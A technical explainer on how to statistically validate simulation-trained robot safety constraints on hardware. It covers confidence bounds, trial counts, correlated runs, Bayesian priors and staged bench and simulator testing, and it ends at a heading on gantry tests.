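# Statistical validation of simulation-derived safety constraints in staged robot hardware tests

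## What it means to say that a simulated safety constraint holds on a robot

Engineers train many robot controllers in simulation, where a fall damages nothing, and then copy them onto a real robot. The program they copy, called the policy, turns the robot's observations into actions. It usually comes with a safety constraint, which is a condition the robot must meet throughout a run, such as not falling or staying below a force limit. Statistical validation uses a limited number of runs on the real robot to estimate how often it breaks that constraint. This step is necessary because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator's predictions and the robot's behavior under the same command and conditions.

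A safety critic is a learned function that scores how likely a state or action is to lead to a violation. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built one to protect the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, from falling. They let a walking policy fail in simulation under random pushes, where failure means that the robot's base touches the ground or the robot falls over. They kept the 150 time steps before each failure, started a separate recovery policy from those states, and recorded whether it saved the robot. The critic learned to predict that outcome as a number between 0 and 1. When the number drops below 0.9, the recovery policy takes over.

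The simulation tested 2,304 combinations of force, direction and duration with 30 episodes each, for a total of 69,120 episodes. On hardware, a person dragged the robot by a rope and tried to make it fall. Zhang and colleagues collected five failures from each of two rival controllers and none from their own, but they do not report how many times their own controller was pulled. Zero failures in three hundred pulls would support a much stronger claim about how rarely it fails on hardware than zero failures in three.

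### Four forms of the constraint

A cost limit caps a policy's expected total cost. Each time step adds a cost, such as 1 whenever a foot slips. Training often uses domain randomization, which averages the total over many simulators with different friction, masses and delays. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average can underestimate the real cost. It proves that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, so a policy that only just meets its limit in simulation may exceed it on the robot.

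A safe set is a region that the robot's state must not leave. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires a walking Unitree G1 humanoid to keep its base height at or above 0.67 m, its roll within 0.35 rad and its pitch within 0.5 rad of upright, and its centre of pressure inside the area that its feet span. These limits are defined the same way on the robot as in the simulator, but the policy may fail to keep the real robot within them, and the robot's estimates of its own height and tilt may also be wrong.

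The weak point of a safety critic is the link between its score and the threshold. A state that scores 0.95 in simulation may be one from which the real legs cannot recover. *SLowRL* (2026) reports a related problem in legged robots, where a critic still based on simulated dynamics gave misleading estimates during training on hardware. That critic estimated reward, not safety, but a safety critic seems likely to have the same problem.

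A safety filter changes the policy's commands when they would lead to a violation. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for such a filter when its value functions are exact, but note that the guarantees do not automatically extend to learned ones. The robot uses learned value functions, and its real motors may also deliver the filter's correction too late or too weakly.

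### The claim, piece by piece

Whatever the form, the statement that engineers want at the end looks like this:

*This frozen policy, in conditions drawn from this distribution, violates this constraint in at most a share ε of runs, with confidence 1−δ.*

"This frozen policy" means that the policy does not change during the test. If the team retunes a gain after run 30, the first 30 runs tested a different policy. The critic's threshold and the filter's settings count as part of the policy, since changing either changes what the robot does. A proof about the training method is not enough to show that a particular policy is safe. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that the guarantee in *SPiDR* applies to the training procedure, while a hardware test concerns one trained policy in one real environment. Their own procedure freezes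 each candidate before the test begins.

The probability that a constraint holds depends on the distribution of conditions over which it is measured. In simulation, the *SAC-Loco* controller survived 99.3% of pushes between 200 and 300 N and 84.1% of pushes between 500 and 600 N. Conditions also matter on hardware. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compared one quadruped with its simulator in four environments and found the smallest gap in the laboratory and the largest on a ramp of about 4 degrees, where the robot had to walk backwards against gravity. *CORE-RL* (2026) therefore ties its certificate to an operational design domain, a written list of the conditions in which the certificate applies. The person in the rope test was trying to topple the robot, so the pushes were not a sample of those it will meet in use. The result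 is a stress test and cannot be used to estimate how often the constraint would hold in ordinary runs.

The constraint also needs a precise definition. Suppose the quadruped bangs a thigh hard against a step, recovers and walks on. The *SAC-Loco* definition doesn't count this as a failure. Oh and colleagues include the contact force on every part except the feet in their definition of failure, so the same run may be a violation under theirs.

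People often confuse ε, which limits how often the robot violates the constraint, with δ, which limits how often the test gives a false bound. Suppose ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. An ε of 0.02 means that over a great many runs, no more than 20 in 1,000 contain a violation. A δ of 0.05 means that if 100 laboratories each ran the same campaign on the same robot and reported an upper bound on its violation probability, about 95 or more of those bounds would be true. In the remaining few, the violation probability would be higher than reported, and δ doesn't limit how much higher. If the two values were swapped, the robot could violate the constraint two and a half times as often, but the testers would be wrong less than half as often. The phrase "98% safe" is ambiguous because it could refer to an ε of 0.02 or a δ of 0.02.

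*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a safety level of 1−ε on the next unseen task and, separately, a confidence of 0.99 in that level. Other guarantees combine the two into a single probability. The theorem in *Certify, Then Select* (2026) holds "jointly over calibration and deployment", so its probability accounts for both the chance of unrepresentative test data and the chance of failure in use. Comparing two figures therefore requires knowing which kind of guarantee each one expresses.

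### Why the run is the unit of evidence

A humanoid policy that acts 50 times a second produces 500 time steps in a ten-second episode. These steps are correlated, so they cannot be treated as 500 independent trials. A robot that is falling at step 300 was already tilting at step 299, and every step after the fall is also a violation.

The same per-step violation rate can describe a fairly good robot or a useless one, because it doesn't determine how many runs contain a violation. Suppose each run has 500 time steps and the constraint fails on 0.1% of all steps. If every step of a bad run is a violation, then 0.1% of runs contain one. If each bad run has only a single violation, the share is 500 × 0.001, or 50%.

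This is also why a limit on expected cost is a different constraint from a limit on the probability of any violation during a run. Mestres and colleagues show that the cost limit can imply the probability limit. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per run at or below ε also keeps the violation probability at or below ε. The reverse fails because one violation can last many steps. A robot that falls in 1% of runs and then lies on the floor for 200 steps averages two unsafe steps per run. In their experiments, they trained on a smoothed per-step cost because the all-or-nothing version tended to stall learning, then plotted the share of episodes with at least one violation. The constraint in the training code can therefore differ from the one in the safety claim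 even within one project, and the hardware test has to check the one in the claim.

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a robot hand move objects to a series of target poses and counted a dropped object as a violation. The full test covered 4,800 poses in 96 runs of 50 consecutive poses. Each controller had 24 runs, one for each pairing of four objects with six wrist orientations. The best controller without a filter dropped the object on 16 of 1,200 poses, or 1.3%. At that rate, if drops were independent from one pose to the next, about half of all 50-pose runs would include at least one drop.

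The failures were also unevenly spread across objects. With a camera-based controller and no filter, the hand dropped a wineglass on 51 of 300 goals and a lightbulb on 3 of 300. A pooled rate describes neither object, and testing another thousand goals with the same lightbulb would not help estimate the rate for the wineglass. For this reason, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a whole trajectory as one sample, since it is the smallest unit for which independence is plausible to assume.

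### Independent and exchangeable runs

Runs are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for any other. Most formulas for how many trials a test needs assume that runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Runs are exchangeable when shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is weaker than those two assumptions together, and it is sufficient for conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to bound the next error.

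If a laboratory picks one floor covering at random and does all fifty runs on it, the runs are not independent, because a slippery floor makes falls more likely in all of them. The runs are still exchangeable, because their order carries no information. The laboratory then has fifty runs of evidence about that floor, but the equivalent of close to one run about floors in general.

Many ordinary things break both conditions. Motors warm up, foot rubber wears, battery voltage drops, and operators like to begin with the easy starting poses. Randomizing the order of conditions keeps the easy starts from clustering at the beginning, but it doesn't address wear. Exchangeability must also extend beyond the test. *Certify, Then Select* requires calibration and deployment episodes to be exchangeable with each other, and it also assumes that the moving hazard does not react to the robot, which is false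 for a pedestrian who steps aside to avoid it.

### Which number to bound

Recording each run only as "violation" or "no violation" is simple but loses information. A safety margin keeps more of it by giving each run a signed number, which is negative exactly when the robot broke the constraint and otherwise measures how close the run came to breaking it. For the robot hand, Chuang and colleagues take 0.3 m minus the distance between object and hand. For the quadruped, Oh and colleagues take the smallest of three normalized margins: trunk clearance, body tilt and contact force away from the feet. The margin of the whole run is the lowest value at any moment. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, likewise score an entire trajectory with one number that is non-negative exactly when the trajectory was safe. The size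 of the margin, unlike its sign, depends on how someone chose to weigh centimetres against degrees and newtons, so comparisons of size are less reliable.

Several statistics can summarize the margins from many runs. Let the loss of a run be its margin with the sign flipped, so a positive loss means a violation. The expected loss is the mean. The value at risk at level τ is the smallest number y such that a run's loss is at most y with probability at least τ. The conditional value at risk at level τ is the average loss over the worst 1−τ share of runs.

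Here are two invented quadrupeds whose trunks must stay at least 20 cm above the floor, with ten runs each and margins in centimetres.

- Robot A: 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, −20
- Robot B: 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1, −1, −1

| Measure over the ten runs | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of runs with a violation | 10% | 20% | A |
| Expected cost (cm) | −0.8 | −3.2 | B |
| Value at risk, τ = 0.8 (cm) | −2 | −1 | A |
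| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.8 (cm) | 9 | 1 | B |

Robot A hit the floor once, while Robot B dipped a centimetre too low twice. Value at risk ranks A as safer because it excludes everything beyond the chosen level, including the crash. Expected cost ranks B as safer, but partly for a bad reason: B walks taller on its good runs, which offsets its violations in the mean. Conditional value at risk is calculated from only the two worst runs, which for A include the crash.

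If all violations are equally bad, as with a dropped glass, the violation probability is the right target. Value at risk then adds nothing, since a value at risk of zero or less at level τ is equivalent to a violation probability of at most 1−τ. If severity matters, conditional value at risk fits better. However, Vincent and colleagues explain that no finite sample can bound an expected cost or a conditional value at risk without a prior limit on how bad a run can get, because the sample could always miss a rare, enormous cost. In the example, the floor provides this limit, since no trunk can end up more than 20 cm too low, but contact forces have no comparable limit.

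### Two ways to be wrong

A robot usually passes a test if the upper bound on its violation probability is at or below the limit ε. False acceptance means passing a robot whose true violation probability is above ε, and false rejection means failing one that meets the limit.

Vincent and colleagues prove that a test of this form has a false acceptance rate of at most δ. They state the result for simulated runs, assuming the simulator exactly matches reality, and note that repeated runs on a physical robot can be used instead. Without physical runs, the results from the 69,120 simulated quadruped episodes are very precise but apply only to the simulator.

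A bound can be wrong without making the decision wrong. Suppose the limit is 5%, the test yields a bound of 3%, and the true value is 4%. The bound is false, but the robot is still acceptable. Tangri and Calliess make this point in a remark titled "Bound failure is not safety failure", and it follows that false acceptances are no more common than false bounds.

The guarantee limits the chance that an unsafe robot passes, but it does not limit the chance that a robot which passed is unsafe, because that also depends on what the team sends to the test. Suppose the team tests 100 candidate policies, 80 of them over the limit, and δ is 0.05. On average, up to 4 of the 80 pass. If 4 do pass, and the test is so short that only half of the 20 good policies pass, then 4 of the 14 accepted policies, or 29%, are over the limit.

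A false acceptance endangers people near the robot, who mostly have not agreed to the risk. A false rejection falls mostly on the developer, who faces further training, more hardware hours and delay, though users also lose something when a better controller goes unused. In the setting of Tangri and Calliess, an older policy that is already safe keeps running after a refusal, so false rejections reduce performance but not safety. δ limits only false acceptance, so a test that fails every robot satisfies any δ. Since the developer saves money by loosening ε or δ while others carry the added risk, both numbers should be set before the first run, preferably by someone outside the development team.

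## How many trial runs it takes to bound a rare violation

Suppose a robot violates its constraint with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. It gets through n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. If a team accepts the robot only when all n runs are clean, a robot exactly at the limit ε passes with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse one passes less often. To keep false acceptance at or below δ, the team needs

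(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

The inequality turns round because ln(1 − ε) is negative.

| Limit ε | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, but making the limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. If a run takes ten minutes including the reset, 299 runs take about 50 hours of robot time and 2,995 take about 500.

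For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, by which n clean runs bound the violation probability at about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule is slightly conservative, especially when there are few runs. After ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

### What one violation costs

When violations do occur, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k violations in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have had probability exactly δ:

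Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. A spreadsheet can compute the solution as the 1−δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-violation rule.

To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%, a test needs 59 runs if it allows no violations, 93 if it allows one, and 124 if it allows two. For a 1% limit, the counts are 299, 473, and 628.

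A common mistake is to read the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval as the one-sided 95% bound. The two-sided interval allots only 2.5% error probability to its upper end, so after 299 runs without a violation it gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the violation rate, compared with 1.0% for the one-sided bound.

A team that planned 59 runs and saw one violation has an upper bound of 7.8% on the violation rate. It can't then do 34 more runs and treat the total as a 93-run test, because a robot exactly at the 5% limit would get two chances to pass and would pass about 7.5% of the time. Some stopping rules account for the second chance, but the team has to choose one in advance. Throwing out the run with the violation because a cable snagged also raises the chance of passing, unless the test plan already listed snagged cables as grounds for exclusion.

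### Good robots fail short tests

The 299-run test rarely passes a robot that exceeds the violation limit, but it also fails many robots that meet it. The power of the test is the probability that a robot meeting the limit passes. For a robot with a true violation probability of 0.5%, half the limit, the power is 0.995^299, or about 22%. At 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, it is about 74%.

Allowing a few violations, and paying for them with more runs, raises the power without raising the false acceptance rate. These are the options for a 1% limit at 95% confidence:

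| Violations allowed | Runs | Pass rate at true 1% | Pass rate at true 0.5% | Pass rate at true 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

To choose n, the team fixes ε and δ, estimates the robot's true violation probability, and decides what chance of passing it wants at that probability. It then works down the table to the first row that gives that chance. If the true probability is 0.1% and the team wants a 90% chance of passing, 473 runs with one violation allowed are enough. If it is 0.5%, even an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,940 runs, with up to 12 violations allowed, because 0.5% is much harder to distinguish from 1% than 0.1% is.

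The guess about the true violation rate usually comes from simulation or a pilot and can be badly off. If a team expects a rate of 0.1% but the robot's true rate is 0.5%, the team will think its 473-run test has a 92% chance of success when the real chance is 32%. A wrong guess wastes the developer's time but doesn't weaken the protection against false acceptance, which depends only on n, ε and the number of violations allowed.

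### Runs, hours and steps

People who work near a robot care about falls per shift, not falls per run. If violations arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the number in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the upper bound on λ after k violations solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) e^(−λT) (λT)^i / i! = δ.

After T hours of testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hourly violation rate λ is 3.00/T if there were no violations, 4.74/T if there was one, 6.30/T if there were two and 7.75/T if there were three. A run lasting t hours contains at least one violation with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

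A series of 299 thirty-second walks without a fall supports the claim that the robot falls in at most 1% of runs. Those walks total only 2.5 hours, so the bound on the rate is 1.2 falls per hour, and a robot at that bound would fall about ten times in an eight-hour shift. Bounding the rate at one fall per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a fall, or 125 days of continuous walking.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extend the conversion to single computing steps. If a program handles K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p, a mission of length t fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp). At 50 control steps a second, 1.2 falls an hour is the same rate as one fall per 150,000 steps, though the per-step figure sounds much safer.

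These conversions assume a constant rate. Real robots may fall mostly in the first seconds, when they stand up, or after twenty minutes, when the motors are hot. Thirty-second runs can't detect those later falls, however many are done. Butler and Finelli note that a rate that changes over the mission makes the problem harder, because the tester must sample every stage. Test runs should therefore last as long as the runs the claim covers.

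### When 300 runs are worth 77

The formulas also assume independent runs, which runs on the same day rarely are. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Let the runs come in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in one group. Then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective runs = n / design effect.

Here are four ways to collect 300 clean runs, assuming ρ = 0.1 for runs on the same day:

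| Plan | Design effect | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 days, 1 run each | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 days, 5 runs each | 1.4 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 10 days, 30 runs each | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 1 day, 300 runs | 30.9 | 10 | 27% |

The correction is rough because it describes the spread of an average, while a bound from zero violations depends on how the violation probability varies between days. If that probability follows a beta distribution across days, with the same ρ, the ten-day plan gives a bound of about 2.2% instead of 3.8%. Both bounds are at least twice the nominal 1%.

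A test with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The value has to come from violations in earlier tests or from an educated guess. Safety margins help a little, since they vary even when no run has a violation. If they differ much more between days than within a day, the runs are clustered. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead uses a model in which a failure that directly follows another failure has its own unknown probability, and the assessor states how confident they are that the runs depend on one another.

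Most laboratories test one robot, which puts every run in a single group. The effective number of runs then never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same robot. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand runs count as fewer than ten independent runs for a claim about the whole model line.

In *CopyQuad* (2026), policies survived at least as long on a physical ANYmal-D quadruped as in simulation. For one behavior, offering a paw, a policy from one training seed tipped over in simulation only when the simulator sampled a weak actuator, which the one physical robot never had. *CopyQuad* concludes that the simulated range was wider than the hardware required. That is reasonable for this robot, but another ANYmal-D, or this one after two years of wear, might have a weak actuator. More runs on the same robot wouldn't settle the question, and testing a second and third robot would help more.

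### What published trial counts bound

Papers on moving policies from simulation to hardware usually report only a success count, though confidence bounds are easy to add. The bounds in the table below are one-sided, at 95% confidence, and assume that runs are independent, which makes them all tighter than they should be.

| Hardware test | Runs | Failures | Upper bound on failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
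| *SPiDR* quadruped, one policy | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| *SPiDR* quadruped, five policies pooled | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Humanoid motions from text prompts | 177 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Humanoid parkour, single obstacles | 30 | 1 | 15% |
| Humanoid parkour, heights outside training range | 15 | 2 | 36% |
| Humanoid parkour, combined courses | 5 | 1 | 66% |

*SPiDR* (As et al.) reports ten trials per policy on a Unitree Go1, with no falls. Training used five random seeds, so the pooled count is 50 if each of the five policies got ten trials. Fifty trials without a fall bound the policies' average fall probability at 5.8% with 95% confidence, but one of the five could be much worse than that. The paper also reports five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car. Five runs without a violation would bound the violation probability at 45% with the same confidence.

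*SPiDR* constrained an expected cost, not falls. The cost rose by 1 at each time step when any joint entered the outer part of its range. *SPiDR* also recommends tuning the strength of the safety penalty on the real robot, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost closely matches the budget. This removes the margin below the budget that a short test relies on, so the tuned policy will often fail a fair test of the limit. The tuning runs also can't count as test runs.

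Ten trials were enough to compare the paper's method with a rival, RAMU, which followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. A difference that large is clear without 299 runs. However, observing no falls in ten trials does not establish a safety level.

The largest count in the table comes from *Sample, Simulate, Select* by Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026). They generated motions from text prompts, screened them in simulation and played 177 of them once each on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The runs took place over two days under a gantry (an overhead frame that would catch a fall), and all 177 ended with the robot standing. They report a lower bound of 0.98 on the success rate, from a two-sided interval, which is consistent with the 1.7% bound on the failure rate here.

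The runs came in 23 sessions of up to eight motions. If outcomes within a session have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 177 runs are equivalent to about 106 independent runs, and the bound rises to 2.8%. The bound also applies only to this robot and to motions that pass the screening. Two kneeling motions failed the screening because they fell just short of the required pelvis height. When Memmesheimer and Behnke tried them anyway, the robot went down unstably and did not recover.

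The definition of a violation matters more than either correction. The operator judged 21 of the 177 motions unstable, meaning the robot wobbled visibly or did not perform the motion as prompted. If instability counted as a violation, the upper bound would be about 17%.

In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), the Noetix E1 humanoid cleared single obstacles in 29 of 30 trials. The one failure raised the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to 15%. A trial counted as a failure if the robot did not cross and land stably without help, so failures include more than dangerous falls. The five combined courses are closest to real use because the robot crosses several obstacles without a reset, but they have by far the weakest bound.

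None of these tests supports a 1% limit. The 177-run test comes closest, but it used screened motions on a known floor, which are mild conditions.

### Where counting runs out

A laboratory can reach a 1% limit by counting runs, but the acceptable rates for machines that can kill people are far lower. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-violation rule to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

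The figure of 275 million miles is the best case. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the same rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The objection doesn't affect either figure here, because the 275 million comes from the exact formula and the normal approximation works well with 96 expected deaths.

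By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that seemed out of reach in 2016. If no one had died in any crash involving its cars, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human figure. With one death, it would be 1.75. The Poisson formula is less suitable for higher counts, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

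The human benchmark would also need adjusting, because the two sources cover different driving conditions. The RAND figure includes every kind of American road and vehicle, even motorcycles. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and comes from cities with no appreciable snow.

The same mileage is enough to bound more common events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer, which works out to about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo marks a crash as unknown in this category if it couldn't get the police report in time, but even if three more crashes were serious, the bound would be about a fifth of the benchmark. This is strong evidence that the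 cars are in far fewer serious crashes on those streets than human drivers would be.

However, this is evidence about an average over software versions. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. If the current release had driven a tenth of the miles with no serious crash, its bound would be 0.11 per million miles, about half the human benchmark. That would still be useful, but much weaker than the pooled figure.

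Aviation's safety requirement is too strict for any fleet to demonstrate by driving or flying. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This limit is reasonable because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's mileage is about 11 million hours of driving. If an event never happened in that time, the upper bound on its rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 280 times the aviation limit.

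Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure for a single test system would be 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. With 10,000 systems running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

Using the record of faults found and fixed still requires testing for much longer than the failure interval being claimed. Littlewood and Strigini examined such a record from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.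 A repair can also add a new fault, and the earlier record does not limit how bad that fault may be.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Starting from a prior

The counting rules ignore what was known about the robot before the first run. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a Bayesian reply to the RAND study called this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions that already give some confidence in its safety. On this view, the useful question is how much the test adds to that confidence.

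A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown violation probability, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and after n clean runs the parameters become a and b + n. With a = b = 1, which treats every violation probability as equally likely, 298 clean runs give a 95% probability that the robot meets a 1% limit, one fewer than the classical rule requires.

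With a = 1 and b = 200, the team needs only 99 clean runs. Before any runs, this prior implies an 87% chance that the robot meets the limit, and it has the same effect on the result as 199 extra clean runs. The "95%" is now the probability that this particular robot meets the limit, if the prior was right.

Few assessors can defend a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to details of the prior that nobody has justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference needs only one limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". The method then searches all priors that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the least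 favorable answer.

Suppose that the statement is 80% confidence in a violation probability of at most 0.1%, and the team wants 95% confidence in at most 1%. For a clean test, the worst prior puts 80% of its weight at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. Moving the first weight lower would make clean runs more likely for a good robot, and moving the second higher would make them less likely for a bad one. Either change would help the robot's case. After n clean runs, the odds that the robot meets the limit are

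(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.999 / 0.99)^n.

An assessor who starts at 80% confidence needs 173 clean runs to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. With a starting confidence of 90%, 83 runs are enough. At 50%, it takes 326, more than the classical 299. If the initial 80% referred to the 1% limit itself, the worst-case prior would put all its weight around 1%, and no number of clean runs would raise the confidence above 80%.

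The main objection to Bayesian arguments for safety is that the result depends heavily on the prior. Raising the prior confidence from 80% to 90% saves 90 runs, and the team can't tell from the test which figure was right. The developer usually supplies the prior and also pays for the runs. Conservative inference removes the hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior distribution, but the stated 80% still needs support. Simulated runs could provide it if there is evidence that they predict how the hardware behaves. Without support that an outsider can check, the classical count is the safer basis for acceptance, even though it discards useful information.

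Experience with an earlier version is another possible source of prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that strong prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, but doubts that data from previous versions can provide it for machine-learned software, because nobody can explain what changed inside the model. A change of surroundings may be easier to handle. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) assign a reduced weight to failure-free operation in the old setting and combine it with evidence from the new one. The weight is a judgment, but it is explicit, so critics can dispute it.

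Teams can also make a smaller claim that covers only the next period of operation. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after T clean hours the probability of another t clean hours is T / (T + t). After 300 clean hours, the next 300 have a 50% chance of being clean, but the next 30 have a 91% chance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping that builds on this kind of forecast. The method uses conservative Bayesian bounds on failure-free operation over a limited period ahead, and ties each stage of deployment to those bounds so that exposure starts small while there is little evidence.

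## Testing in stages: bench, gantry, tether and free running

Exposure can also start small inside the laboratory. Before a humanoid walks freely, engineers usually test it in stages: in a second simulator, with the real computer and motors on a bench, on a gantry that holds the robot up, on a slack tether that only catches it if it falls, in slow runs inside a fenced area, and finally in free running. A fault does less damage in an early stage than in a late one. Only free running tests the robot under the conditions in the safety claim, so a failure at an earlier stage can disqualify the robot, but a clean run there doesn't count toward the 299 that a 1% limit requires.

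### A second simulator

A policy can depend on quirks of the simulator it was trained in. Running it in a different simulator exposes that dependence and any programming errors.

Claude Opus, Chekuri and colleagues, in *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra* (2026), describe both kinds of fault. (The first listed author is an AI model made by Anthropic.) The team moved Sonic, a whole-body controller that NVIDIA developed on the Unitree G1, to a different humanoid. Their first policy walked well in IsaacLab, the simulator that trained it, but in a second simulator, MuJoCo, it fell after 2.43 seconds on average. They spent weeks adjusting contact and motor settings before they found three errors:

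- IsaacLab modeled each foot as one solid mesh and MuJoCo modeled it as a cluster of small spheres.
- The deployment code passed the six numbers that describe the desired heading in the wrong order.
- An adapter between two programs rearranged the policy's inputs the wrong way round.

Correcting the order of the six numbers without retraining raised the average time before a fall to 5.48 seconds. After the team retrained the policy with matching feet, it lasted the full 30 seconds in every test.

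Automatic checks had missed the heading error because they compared the overall size of two sets of numbers, which stays the same when the order changes. The team now recommends comparing each input, position by position, with a saved reference. They found the foot error by giving IsaacLab the sphere feet instead of making MuJoCo gentler. The share of motions that ended in a fall then rose from zero to 67% for the most trained policy.

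Two simulators can still agree and both be wrong. If they load the same file and it gives the wrong mass for the torso, comparing them will not reveal the error. Neither simulator includes the robot's real computer or motors.

### The bench

Menlo, the maker of the Asimov humanoid, runs the robot's unmodified firmware against emulated sensors and motors. The motor datasheet gives a response time of 0.4 ms, but real response times vary. In Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), the emulator therefore delays each reply by a random 0.4 to 2 ms. The random delays expose software that works only when every message arrives on time.

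Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* traces severe oscillation at startup to two causes, both of which Menlo had to fix. Motor replies arrived in a different order from the requests, so the policy responded to old readings as if they were real movement and overcorrected, which shook the legs. The gains also damped the joints too little.

An emulated motor can't overheat or run out of torque, so the bench also needs real motors. Claude Opus and colleagues propose tests that leave out the policy, such as stepping each joint to a new angle, letting an arm hang against gravity and dropping a foot onto the floor. Each test isolates one part of the model. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, Morgenstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, said that most of the struggles laboratories have with learned controllers come from poor measurement of the robot.

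The bench log should include the time of every command and reply, the commanded and delivered torque, and the motor's temperature and voltage. If a motor responds more slowly than any motor in the training simulations, the policy needs retraining. Bench tests don't cover balance or the contact between foot and floor.

### On the gantry

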